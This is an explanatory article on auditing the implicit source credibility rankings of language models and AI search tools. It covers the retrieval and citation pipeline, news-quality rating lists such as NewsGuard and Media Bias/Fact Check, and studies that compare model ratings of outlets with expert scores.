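# Auditing which sources language models treat as credible

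## What a source credibility hierarchy is and where it enters an answer

A source credibility hierarchy is the order in which a language model favours sources, or kinds of source, when other things are equal. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many models now search the web before answering, and the pages they find often disagree. Their answers can follow a ranking of sources that nobody wrote down, and an audit tries to recover that ranking without looking inside the model.

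In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot when their town's recycling centre closes on Saturdays. The council's website lists 4 p.m. The local newspaper reported in March that the council had moved Saturday closing to noon. On a town forum, a user who went there last weekend writes that staff shut the gates at 3. If the chatbot answers "noon", it ranks the newspaper above the council on a matter the council decides. If it answers "4 p.m.", it ranks an official page of unknown age above two reports that may be more recent. It could give all three times, but it would have to list one first, and its wording would probably treat one as the rule and the others as exceptions. Even if it answers "the sources disagree, so phone ahead", it gives the council the same credibility as an anonymous forum user.

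The ranking is hard to see here because other things are not equal. A reader might believe the newspaper's story because it is recent and describes a decision, regardless of who printed it. Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, point out that credibility has no single agreed definition, and that a credibility judgement is always about either a piece of content or the source that spreads it. An auditor has to keep the content constant to measure how much the source counts.

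### Source credibility in people

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, the psychologists Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students booklets of four short articles on current controversies, with the name of an author or periodical at the end of each. The same article appeared under different names in different booklets. One article, on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine, was attributed to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, in others. In a survey five days earlier, 93.7% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1.3% had said the same of *Pravda*.

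A net 36% of the 25 students who read the submarine article under Oppenheimer's name moved towards its conclusion, compared with a net 0% of the 36 who read it under *Pravda*'s. Across all four topics, the net movement was 23.0% for the trusted names and 6.6% for the distrusted ones. The groups were small and the effect was uneven. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist's name moved slightly more readers than *Fortune* magazine's did.

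The students learned the facts about equally well under either kind of name, answering 84.0% and 81.5% of the quiz questions correctly, a gap that chance could easily produce. The name did affect what they accepted, but four weeks later that difference had gone. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered the content but no longer connected it with the source. They also acknowledged that, without an unsigned version of the articles, they could not tell whether a trusted name increased belief or a distrusted one reduced it. An audit that only compares named sources with each other has the same limitation.

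Later work sorted credibility by where the judgement comes from. Tseng and Fogg (1999), in *Credibility and Computing Technology*, define credibility as believability and treat it as the audience's perception rather than a property of the source. *Presumed credibility* rests on general assumptions about a kind of source, such as that a council knows its own opening hours. *Reputed credibility* rests on what third parties report, and *surface credibility* on simple inspection. Fogg's book *Persuasive Technology* gives web examples of all three: an address ending in ".org" for presumed credibility, an award from a computer magazine for reputed, and a professional-looking design for surface. Tseng and Fogg add *experienced credibility*, which builds through first-hand dealings over time. A chatbot has no such history with a forum user it encounters only once.

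In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) applied the concepts of presumed and reputed credibility to language models. Their overall ranking, based on 13 models, puts government sources first. Their experiments isolate one step in producing an answer. A deployed product has several other steps before and after it, and a source can gain an advantage over others at each one.

### From the question to the cited answer

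**Training.** A model can answer entirely from the information stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the council's old timetable appeared on enough websites in the training text, the chatbot may produce "4 p.m." without looking anything up, so last weekend's forum post has no effect on the answer. How often this happens depends heavily on the model. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Training may also leave a model with associations with particular names, which can matter when it later finds a page bearing one of those names.

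**The search query.** ChatGPT typically rewrites a user's question into one or more targeted search queries, and it may draw on the user's approximate location and saved memories, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded these queries as ChatGPT ran in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*. In every run they could observe with the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant settings, the query differed from what the user had typed.

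The rewriting can favour some sources over others. A query for "council recycling centre opening hours" suits the council's page, while one for "recycling centre shut early Saturday" suits the forum. The language of the query matters too. When users asked in Chinese, roughly two thirds of the runs in those two settings searched only in English. Some queries use the operator "site:" to confine the search to a given website, so the model favours a source before reading what it contains on the point. The GPT-5.4 Thinking setting, which searches in several rounds, used this operator in 25.1% of its first-round queries and 54.7% of its later ones.

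**The retrieved list.** In retrieval, a search system fetches documents for the model, but a page must first be eligible. According to Google's guide for website owners, a page must be in its search index and eligible to appear in search with a text snippet. Google's ordinary ranking systems then decide what its AI features receive. OpenAI asks sites to allow its crawler. A town forum that blocks crawlers may therefore be excluded at this step, regardless of how the model would have judged it.

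The engines return very different results from among the eligible pages. In chat logs that 613 users donated, Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were entirely absent from Claude's. Claude therefore had no Reddit posts to draw on, but someone who compared only the finished answers might conclude that it rates forums as less credible.

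**The text the model reads.** Search tools give the model excerpts of very different lengths. With GPT-5.5 Instant, Jiang and colleagues found that 16.9% of excerpts from cited pages were at least 500 characters long, compared with 1.9% of those from uncited pages. This is a correlation, and long excerpts may simply come from certain kinds of site or from pages near the top of the search results. Still, a newspaper story with three paragraphs on the new hours could plausibly be cited over a council timetable whose excerpt contains little more than a heading.

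**Synthesis.** The model now has all three closing times in its input and has to write a sentence. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when two documents, or a document and the model's memory, disagree about a fact. The model's own source credibility hierarchy shows most directly at this step, because the model has all the competing claims. A page can influence the answer without being cited. When Amani and colleagues broke answers into single claims and looked for support, between 14% and 53% of the claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok matched pages that the search had returned but the answer had not cited. A match does not prove that the model took the claim from that page, and automated judges did the matching, but the range is too large to ignore. For this reason, *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) separates how often a platform selects a page from how much the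 page appears to influence the answer.

**Displayed citations.** Most retrieved pages get no link. In a typical GPT-5.5 Instant run, Jiang and colleagues counted about 23 main candidate pages and 6.5 cited ones, including supporting pages that the screen may not list separately. In the donated logs, the citation rate, which is the share of retrieved pages that an answer cites, ranged from 1.8% for Grok to 34.1% for DeepSeek. For 2025 systems, *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) found that Perplexity visited about a dozen relevant websites and credited only a few.

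Links can also appear for reasons unrelated to the evidence. ChatGPT's "Sources" panel mixes cited pages with other relevant links. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* (2026) announced labels, inside AI answers, for links to sites the user has already chosen as favourites, and reported that people are twice as likely to click through to such a site. A user's favourite local newspaper could therefore get the click without having influenced the answer. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a citation list reflects both the sources behind an answer and other features of the answer, so nobody should treat it as an approximate record of what the model used. The researchers run a company that sells such measurements, and their conclusion weakens the case for the simplest version of their own product.

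### Stated preference, revealed preference and citation profile

An auditor can measure this process at three points. *Stated preference* is the ranking a model gives when asked directly which sources it trusts. For the recycling centre, the auditor could ask the chatbot whether councils or local papers are more credible. *Revealed preference* is the ranking an auditor infers from which source's claim or item the model chooses in a task. The auditor could give the chatbot conflicting reports, swap the source names, and record which closing time it adopts. The *citation profile* is the distribution of sources that a deployed system links to in its answers. The auditor could ask the live product the question a few hundred times and count the links to each source.

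Asking a model which sources it trusts is the easiest method, and it often predicts the results of the others. Schuster and colleagues compared asking with choosing in 195 cases, made up of 13 models and 15 contrasts between sources. In 139 of them, asking produced a stronger preference in the same direction. In 38, the model reversed itself, significantly favouring one source when asked and the other when it had to settle a conflict. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agreement varied widely from model to model. GPT-4.1-Mini, for example, leaned towards news accounts with fewer followers when asked and towards those with more when it chose between stories. Both experiments used models well behind the current ones, so the exact rate of reversal may have changed, but it still takes a test to show whether a model's stated view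 of sources matches its choices between their claims.

A model's citation profile cannot be inferred from its revealed preference, because the experimenter chooses the documents in a preference test. A model that always favors the council's account will still show no council links if the search engine never returns the council's page. Revealed preference cannot be inferred from citations either, because frequent links to a newspaper may reflect the engine's ranking, the wording of the queries or the display rules, even if the model has no preference for that newspaper.

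The profile can also change when a query is repeated, which need not be true of a controlled choice. When Mehri and colleagues sent ChatGPT the same query more than once on the same occasion, two answers shared on average about 30% of all the websites that appeared in either. One answer is therefore a poor guide to the profile, let alone to anything underneath it. The profile is still the right thing to measure for someone who wants to know which publishers ChatGPT's users see, because a laboratory ranking would not show this.

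### Why the ranking is "implicit"

Researchers call such a hierarchy implicit, or latent, because they infer it from behaviour. Schuster and colleagues, for example, record the probability a model assigns to each of two conflicting answers, add source names to the documents, and measure how much the probabilities change. The result describes the model's outputs and does not require the model to hold a belief such as "councils are reliable". Nor does it establish whether the model has any good reason for the pattern, or whether a reader gains testimonial warrant, the entitlement to believe a claim because a source asserted it.

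Calling a model's preferences among sources a "hierarchy" requires evidence that they form a ranking. If a model chose the council over the newspaper, the newspaper over the forum, and the forum over the council, its choices would form a loop and the sources could not be ranked. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 models on four broad kinds of source and found no loops.

A model's measured preference for a source can be far from a settled opinion about the organisation. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the label gave its name, but in 53% when the label gave its X handle, @apfactcheck.

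## Choosing a standard of source quality to compare models against

An audit may find that a chatbot ranks the newspaper above the council and the council above the town forum. To judge that ranking, the auditor needs a second one to compare it with. Most audits of news use a *domain quality score*, a number that rates the reliability of a whole website and usually comes from expert ratings. But experts do not all rate the same thing, so a model's ranking can agree closely with one set of scores and poorly with another.

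### Ratings by professionals and editors

NewsGuard is a company whose journalists check news sites against nine pass-fail criteria, worth 100 points in total. Under NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, a site earns 22 points for not publishing seriously false or misleading content at a significant level, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, 12.5 for correcting errors, 12.5 for keeping news and opinion apart, and 10 for avoiding deceptive headlines. The other 25 points are for transparency about ownership, advertising, editors and authors.

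The score measures how a newsroom works more than how often its stories are true. An accurate site that failed all four transparency criteria would still score 75, which NewsGuard labels "Generally Credible". A site that fails the first criterion may well fail the second too, because NewsGuard lists the first failure as a reason for the second. A site that failed only those two would score exactly 60. Researchers commonly count only sites below 60 as unreliable, as *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* does, so they would not count this site as unreliable.

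Media Bias/Fact Check is an independent website that rates the accuracy and political leaning of news outlets. Its reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories. According to the site's *Methodology*, failed fact checks from the past five years make up 40% of the factual rating, sourcing and transparency 25% each, and one-sidedness 10%.

The site also publishes a credibility rating, which adds points for things other than accuracy. An outlet with a "High" factual rating gets 3 points. If it is also politically neutral, widely read and more than ten years old, it gets 6 more, for a total of 9 out of 10. A new outlet with the same factual rating, a clear left or right leaning and few readers gets only 1 more, for a total of 4, which is "Medium Credibility". An auditor who wants to know whether a model prefers accurate sources should use the factual rating, because a model that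 simply preferred large, old, centrist outlets would score well against the credibility rating.

Wikipedia's editors maintain a list of "perennial sources", which summarises their repeated arguments over whether particular sources are fit to cite. Many entries end in a category such as "reliable", "unreliable" or "no consensus". The editors are judging only whether a source can support a statement in an encyclopedia, and sources that nobody has argued about may be missing. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which merge dozens of lists, include 685 domains from the English-language version. Science Feedback turned the editors' verdicts into numbers, which look more exact than the discussions behind them. It started "reliable" sources at 0.875, disputed ones at 0.5 and "unreliable" ones at 0.125, then adjusted for the editors' wording.

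### Ratings by the public

Ratings by ordinary readers can also serve as a standard. In 2019 the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments in which about 2,000 people rated their trust in 60 news sites: 20 mainstream outlets, 22 "hyperpartisan" sites that give slanted coverage of real events, and 18 sites that publish fabricated news. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the same sites. When Pennycook and Rand gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the public's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the fact-checkers' ratings, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one.

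That figure is less useful to an auditor than it looks. Nieman Lab's *Individually, people aren’t great at judging news sources* (2019) quotes the researchers' caveat that the agreement came largely from the very low ratings both groups gave to hyperpartisan and fake sites. The two groups disagreed much more about mainstream outlets, so this standard is weakest when a chatbot has to choose between two established newspapers.

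Pennycook and Rand also found that the crowd did much worse when they excluded ratings from people who did not know the outlet. Raters seem to mark down sites they do not know, which helps expose obscure hoax sites but would also penalise an honest local paper unknown outside its town.

The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveys trust in news brands for its annual *Digital News Report*, which covers most EU countries and some large markets elsewhere. Using the 2023 edition's data, Science Feedback gave a top score to 211 outlets that at least half of respondents trusted and fewer than a quarter distrusted. If credibility is what the audience perceives, as Tseng and Fogg define it, such surveys measure it directly, but they measure reliability only to the extent that audiences judge it well.

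### Merging the expert lists

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, merged six expert sources into one score for each of 11,520 domains. Three of the sources were NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and the eight fact-checkers from Pennycook and Rand's study. The other three were Ad Fontes Media, whose politically mixed panels rate articles; a compilation of lists of problematic sites by Lasser and colleagues; and the Iffy index of unreliable sites.

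The main difficulty was missing data. NewsGuard had rated 8,178 of the domains and the fact-checkers only 60. The six sources yielded 16 sets of ratings because some rate several qualities, such as accuracy and lack of bias. Lin and colleagues rescaled each set to run from 0 to 1, then used an algorithm that learned from the existing ratings to predict the missing ones. They produced several completed tables and kept the one in which the sources correlated most strongly on average. That choice favours agreement, so the original ratings are better evidence of how far the experts agree.

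The last step was principal component analysis, a method for replacing many related measurements with a few. Write a domain's ratings as x₁, x₂ and so on, each measured from the average for its set. The method looks for weights w₁, w₂ and so on that make the sum

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

vary as much as possible from one domain to the next, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. If the sets order the domains in roughly the same way, this one sum preserves most of the differences between them. Here it captured 68.21% of the total variance. Lin and colleagues rescaled it from 0 to 1 and published it as the domain's score. The public version omits NewsGuard's ratings, because NewsGuard does not allow others to publish aggregates that include them.

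In the original, incomplete ratings, the correlations between pairs of sources ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. Some of this agreement is not independent, because the Iffy index takes its entries from the sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as low in credibility. Individual domains show where the sources diverge:

| Domain | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Lasser | Iffy | Merged score |
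|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.30 |
| What Does It Mean | 0.11 | not rated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.15 |

All the lists put the *New York Times* well above Breitbart. They disagree on whether it ranks above the *Chicago Tribune*, and the merged scores of 0.86 and 0.87 are too close to rank the two papers. Scores for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, range from 0.03 to 1. The site What Does It Mean has a 1 in the Iffy column only because Lin and colleagues gave a 1 to every domain absent from that index.

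The lists also differ in how strict their ratings are. About 80% of the domains that the fact-checkers rated fall below 0.60, compared with 29% of those that Ad Fontes rated, partly because the two rated different kinds of site. The same cut-off therefore means different things on different lists. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, counted a merged score of 0.5 or more as high quality. Common Dreams and Fox News narrowly meet that cut-off but would miss one of 0.55. An auditor who uses a cut-off should report whether the result holds at other cut-offs.

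### Scores of political leaning

Auditors often want to know a source's politics as well as its quality. They can estimate its politics without relying on editors' opinions by looking at who shares its links. Yang and others built the DomainDemo dataset by matching more than 1.5 million Twitter users to their US voter registration records. It gives over 129,000 domains a score between −1, for sites that mainly Democrats share, and +1, for sites that mainly Republicans share. The scores agree well with several existing measures, including Media Bias/Fact Check's.

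The scores still measure a site's audience rather than the content of its articles. Yang labels a site left-leaning if its score is below −0.33, and by that rule BioMed Central, a publisher of scientific journals, leans left while the *Guardian* is in the centre. *Le Monde* and *El País* also count as left-leaning, although their scores reflect only which Americans share their links, not where the papers stand in French or Spanish politics. If a model cites many sources that are left-leaning by this measure, that shows it cites sites American Democrats share, not that it has picked partisan articles.

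### What the scores leave out

In Yang's audit, these scores covered only about 7% of the citations produced by AI search tools. Of the 366,087 citations, 32,865 (9%) went to news sites. The merged quality scores were available for 1,283 of the 1,795 news domains (71.5%), and those domains received 80.8% of the news citations, or roughly 26,600.

Even within news, unscored sites make the estimate of source quality uncertain. Suppose that 90% of the scored news citations go to high-quality sites. The share for all news citations could then be anywhere from 73%, if every unscored site were poor, to 92%, if every one were good. An auditor can report this range instead of treating the scored sites as typical. They probably are not, since in Yang's data a scored news domain received about 21 citations on average and an unscored one about 12.

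**Non-English sources.** Some of the outlets without a quality score are large. They include Sina in China, RBC in Russia, Globo in Brazil and the Chinese portal 163.com, which was among the four news sites that Perplexity's models cited most often. NewsGuard's *FAQ* lists nine countries where it rates the sites that account for about 95% of online engagement with news, and none of them is in Asia, Africa or Latin America. Media Bias/Fact Check says that its scale is still tailored mainly to US politics.

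Even when a domain has a score, the score may be a poor measure of its quality. The domain indiatimes.com hosts the *Times of India* and several other publications, but it has one score, which falls below Yang's cutoff. Google's models cited it more than any other news domain. After Yang controlled for other features of the question and answer, the share of low-quality news citations was 9.8 percentage points higher for English-language questions from India than for those from the United States. The models may cite worse sources for Indian users, or the scores may be inaccurate for Indian publishers.

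Wider lists introduce assumptions of their own. The Science Feedback dataset covers 24,118 domains from more than 100 countries. Three of its Italian components are blacklists, so every site on them gets a zero. It also gives a perfect score to 892 university domains and 6,246 domains of research centres simply because they appear in academic rankings. A model that rates every university as credible will automatically agree with those university scores. Science Feedback also offers predicted scores for more than 700,000 domains, which a machine-learning model derives from the links between sites. These predictions can reproduce errors in the ratings used to train the model.

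**Local sources.** A small-town paper can easily fall outside the 95% of engagement that NewsGuard aims to cover, although NewsGuard also accepts requests from small sites. An auditor can therefore infer very little from a missing score. According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data*, politically connected networks on the right have produced more than 1,000 websites, many of which imitate local journalism. An unscored local site could be one of these or a long-established newspaper, so auditors should record such sites as unknown and check a sample of them by hand.

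**Sources other than news.** Social media alone received 10% of the citations in Yang's data, slightly more than news did. NewsGuard describes such platforms without scoring them, and Science Feedback considers a single score meaningless for a site full of user-generated content. In the recycling-centre example, probably only the newspaper could have a score, so the standard wouldn't help an auditor judge a model's choice between the council and the forum. For questions like this, an auditor has to consider who is in a position to know. The council sets the official hours, but the forum poster who found the gates shut last Saturday may know better whether the centre was open that day.

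### Whether the raters share a political slant

InfluenceWatch, a reference site run by a conservative research group, records complaints from right-of-center critics that NewsGuard favours traditional newspapers and treats conservative outlets unfairly. NewsGuard denies this. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that merging lists would not remove such a slant if the raters shared it.

Media Bias/Fact Check's own totals show why the dispute is hard to settle. In July 2026 it rated 1,231 right-leaning sources and 527 left-leaning ones as low in credibility, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. It attributes the difference to people submitting more right-leaning sites, and to poor sourcing and anti-science claims on many of them. The larger number of right-leaning sites explains only part of the difference, because among sources with a leaning of at least 2 points on its 10-point scale, the right outnumbers the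 left by about 1.3 to 1 (4,172 to 3,206). The rest could reflect worse journalism by right-leaning sources, harsher ratings of them, or both, and the totals are not enough to tell which.

Pennycook and Rand's results are better evidence, because their readers were not professional raters. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets much less than Democrats did, but still rated them well above hyperpartisan and fake sites. MIT News noted that this agreement challenges the claim that fact-checkers are strongly politically biased. The agreement supports the broad division between mainstream and fringe sites, but gives much weaker support for the ranking of outlets within the mainstream, where Republicans and Democrats differ most.

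Some quality scores also reward political neutrality, which would be a problem even if every rater were impartial. Media Bias/Fact Check awards credibility points for it. Lin and colleagues' 16 sets of ratings include scores for lack of bias alongside scores for accuracy, so a partisan outlet can get a lower merged score without having published anything false. If an auditor then finds that a model's preference for quality goes along with a preference for centrist outlets, the result partly reflects how the score was made. It is safer to use a factual rating on its own and to compare outlets with similar factual ratings but different politics.

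### Whether models have already read the ratings

A model may agree with a list of source ratings because the list was in its training data. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its verdicts openly, Lin and colleagues' scores can be downloaded online, and Wikipedia's discussions of sources are public. NewsGuard's data is proprietary, but the company says its licensees include AI companies. If a model reproduces ratings from its training data, its agreement with them adds no independent evidence that the sources are reliable.

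Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, gave models only the name of an outlet and compared their answers with Media Bias/Fact Check's labels. Meta's Llama 3 70B matched the label for left, center or right in 87.4% of cases. It matched the label for factual reporting in 56.5%, slightly less often than if it had answered "high" every time. If the model had memorised whole entries, it should have done well on both. Its accuracy on political leaning could still come from memorised labels, or from other writing about well-known outlets. Newer models may have memorised more, so this result doesn't rule out that they memorised whole entries.

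How much the circularity matters depends on the purpose of the audit. If the aim is only to check whether a chatbot's choices match expert opinion, it does not matter why they match. But showing that the model can recognise good sources for itself requires testing it on outlets it cannot have read about.

Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, built such a test. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 domains and hid the domain names from the model. Thirty of the domains had appeared only after the release of the models they tested. An adapted version of Mujahid and colleagues' method, which draws on what a model already knows about an outlet, made most of its errors on those new domains. Their own system judged the articles instead, and matched Media Bias/Fact Check's factual rating for 90% of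 domains. This rose to 95% when they gave recent articles more weight, with an article published two years before the latest one counting a third as much. The test removes the outlet's reputation from the input, but it still scores answers against Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, including any slant in them.

### Whether a domain score says anything about an article

Good outlets publish bad articles. Nieman Lab reports that scientists reviewed the ten most popular health articles of 2018, and one of the three they rated very low was a book excerpt in the *Guardian*, an outlet with a merged score of 0.75. The BBC appears more than 100 times in Science Feedback's database of web pages that fact-checkers have examined, partly because it publishes so much and partly because its guests do not have to follow its editorial rules. Conversely, low-quality sites often reprint accurate stories from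 agencies such as the Associated Press.

Checking each article would avoid the problem, but it is slow. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) started with 796 links from Facebook. They dropped 299 because neither the headline nor the opening made a factual claim, and another 34 because the links no longer worked. They drew 207 of the remaining links for professional fact-checkers to rate. An audit with hundreds of thousands of citations could check only a small sample this way.

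A domain score is still a reasonable standard for a question about domains. When an auditor changes only the outlet's name on the same text, the outlets' general records are the relevant comparison. But the score is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. A chatbot that cites the *Guardian*'s book excerpt for medical advice would get full credit for using a high-quality source, so an audit of accuracy has to check the claim itself.

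## Asking models which sources they trust

The easiest audit is to name an outlet and ask a model how credible it is, which requires no documents or search engine. The answer is a stated preference, which may not match how the model chooses between conflicting claims.

### How the audit works

Several later audits followed the design of *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023). The final version, which appeared at the Web Science conference in 2025, expanded the study to nine models. The prompt described the model as an assistant for determining the credibility of websites, gave it one domain name, such as reuters.com, and asked for a rating from 0 (very low credibility) to 1 (very high) with a short explanation. If the model had no knowledge of the site, it had to return −1. All nine models gave Reuters at least 0.9.

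Each query should ask about only one outlet. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) followed this rule in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* because a model given several outlets at once may grade them against each other. Auditors also usually set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero.

The same prompt can produce different ratings, even at temperature zero. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) sent every prompt ten times at that setting. Answers matched the most common answer to the same prompt 98% of the time for Mixtral 8x7B, 95% for Llama 3.3 70B and 87% for GPT-OSS 120B. These figures measure consistency, and a consistent rating can still be wrong.

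The auditor has to remove every −1 before calculating results, or an unknown local paper would rank below the worst hoax site. Only 3,077 of the 7,523 sites (41%) received ratings from all nine of Yang and Menczer's models. Yang and Menczer calculated their results for those sites and again for the sites each pair of raters had in common, and found similar patterns. The auditor also needs to count refusals separately, because those caused by safety training don't depend on how well known the outlet is. GPT-OSS at first gave no valid rating in 8.7% of Wenzel Neves and colleagues' queries, sometimes because it lacked knowledge and sometimes because of its safety training.

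To compare the ratings with expert scores, auditors usually calculate Spearman's rank correlation coefficient, written ρ. It uses only each outlet's place in the order, so a model that rates every outlet 0.2 too low loses nothing. When no outlets tie,

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of outlets and each d is the difference between an outlet's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

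Suppose a model orders the six sites in the earlier table by their merged expert scores, except that it puts the *New York Times* above the *Chicago Tribune* and Fox News above Common Dreams. Four sites are each one place off, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. The expert scores within each swapped pair differ by only 0.01. Swapping Fox News and Breitbart instead would lower ρ by as much as either swap, even though their scores are 0.23 apart.

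### Agreement with experts and between models

Yang and Menczer compared the models' ratings with Lin and colleagues' merged scores, after dropping sites no longer in a web traffic ranking. They tested four models from OpenAI, three from Meta and two from Google. Agreement with the experts averaged 0.50, ranging from 0.45 for o1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B to 0.55 for GPT-4o. The older GPT-3.5 also scored 0.50 under the same conditions, so newer and larger models brought little improvement.

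An average correlation of 0.50 is within the range of correlations between the expert lists. This is still modest, because merging the lists evens out their individual quirks, which should make the combined score easier to match.

The nine models agreed with each other much more closely, at 0.79 on average, but this doesn't show that they rated the outlets independently. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training text, and that much of this text is the same for all of them. If so, they would also share its errors.

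A 2026 replication by Wenzel Neves and colleagues found much higher agreement with experts. Three models' ratings correlated with Media Bias/Fact Check's factual ratings at 0.80 to 0.84 for 27 American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for 20 German ones. But the task was easier. The outlets were prominent enough to appear in opinion surveys and ranged widely in quality. The researchers also averaged each outlet's ratings over two wordings, two languages and ten repeats, which reduces noise. Two of the models named Media Bias/Fact Check in some of their explanations, so they may have been recalling its ratings. The difference between 0.50 and 0.80 is therefore poor evidence that models have become better at judging sources.

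The same study compared the models' credibility ratings with the American public's trust in 27 outlets. The correlation was 0.36 to 0.44 for Democrats and −0.24 to −0.01 for Republicans. With so few outlets, chance could easily produce the Republican figures. Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings showed a similar divide, with correlations of 0.72 for Democrats and −0.47 for Republicans, so the models may be closer to Democrats simply because their ratings are close to those of professional raters.

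These models are well behind the current ones. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) asked newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, to score the credibility of individual articles from 0 to 1. Because the scores are for articles, they can't update the figures for outlets.

### Outlets the model does not know

Yang and Menczer checked 200 sites by hand and found that the models sometimes rated the wrong organisation. For example, aldf.com belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, but five of the nine models mistook it for the Animal Legal Defense Fund (aldf.org) and rated it between 0.8 and 1. A sixth, o1-mini, attributed it to an "American Lebanese Democratic Federation" and rated it 0.7. The other three returned −1, the best answer any model gave.

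Within each company's range, the larger models returned −1 more often and the smaller ones made more of these mistakes. An auditor who judged models by the number of ratings they completed would therefore favour the models that made more mistakes. The explanations are worth keeping because they can expose these mistakes. For example, a score of 0.8 for aldf.com looks plausible until someone reads which organisation it is for.

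An earlier study, *LLMs Left, right, and center* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024), gave GPT-4 the web addresses of 5,877 news sources and asked it to place each on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with Media Bias/Fact Check's labels, but it declined to classify about two thirds of the sources. It was more likely to decline when a site was unpopular or when Media Bias/Fact Check considered it centrist.

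When Hernandes and Corsi divided the sites into four groups by popularity, agreement was lowest in the least popular group, at 0.64. It was highest in the second most popular group, at 0.91, and fell to 0.77 in the most popular. They suggest that famous outlets attract contradictory descriptions. For example, GPT-4 placed the *Economist* right of centre, while Media Bias/Fact Check has it in the centre and two other raters put it slightly to the left. Popularity explained very little of the error on individual sites, since the regression that included it and the site's country accounted for under 2% of the variation. Yang and Menczer also found no clear link between popularity and accuracy among the sites that models rated. Popularity seems to have more effect on whether a model rates a site at all.

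An outlet can be popular in its own country but unfamiliar to a model. Prama and Islam similarly audited Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*. The larger models often refused to rate outlets for lack of information, and the smaller ones were more prone to making things up. An auditor who drops the unrated outlets can get a fairly strong correlation that mostly describes famous, English-language media.

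### Whether the model is evaluating anything

A rating doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Loru and colleagues investigated this by giving six models the text of 2,286 news homepages and asking them whether each outlet was reliable and for keywords explaining their verdict. The models flagged 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rates as unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about a third of them unreliable. This error was more common for outlets on the right than for those in the centre or on the left.

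The keywords for reliable sites included "local news" and "evidence-based". Those for unreliable sites included "conspiracy", "deep state" and the names of Trump and Biden. Keywords that only summarised the homepages overlapped heavily between the two groups, which suggests that the sites covered similar subjects. Loru and colleagues conclude that the models may be relying on word associations, whereas a reviewer would apply standards to evidence. If extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training text, a careful conservative newspaper could get a poor rating because it shares some of that vocabulary. Loru and colleagues call the wider problem *epistemia*, an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification.

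The keywords alone are weak evidence for this. A careful human reviewer would also write "conspiracy" beside a conspiracy site, and nobody tested whether changing the words on a page changed the verdict. Loru and colleagues got better evidence by giving the models only the web address. They scored the verdicts with F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the address, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. The models could therefore achieve most of their performance using what they already associated with the name. That does not prove they ignored the pages, since a NewsGuard reviewer could also rate many outlets from memory.

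Loru and colleagues also had 50 people and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash assess Italian news sites by following the same steps. Both ranked factual accuracy as the most important criterion, but the system usually put transparency about ownership in its top three, while people often put it last. The participants' verdicts bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's, so this difference does not show that people evaluate sources better.

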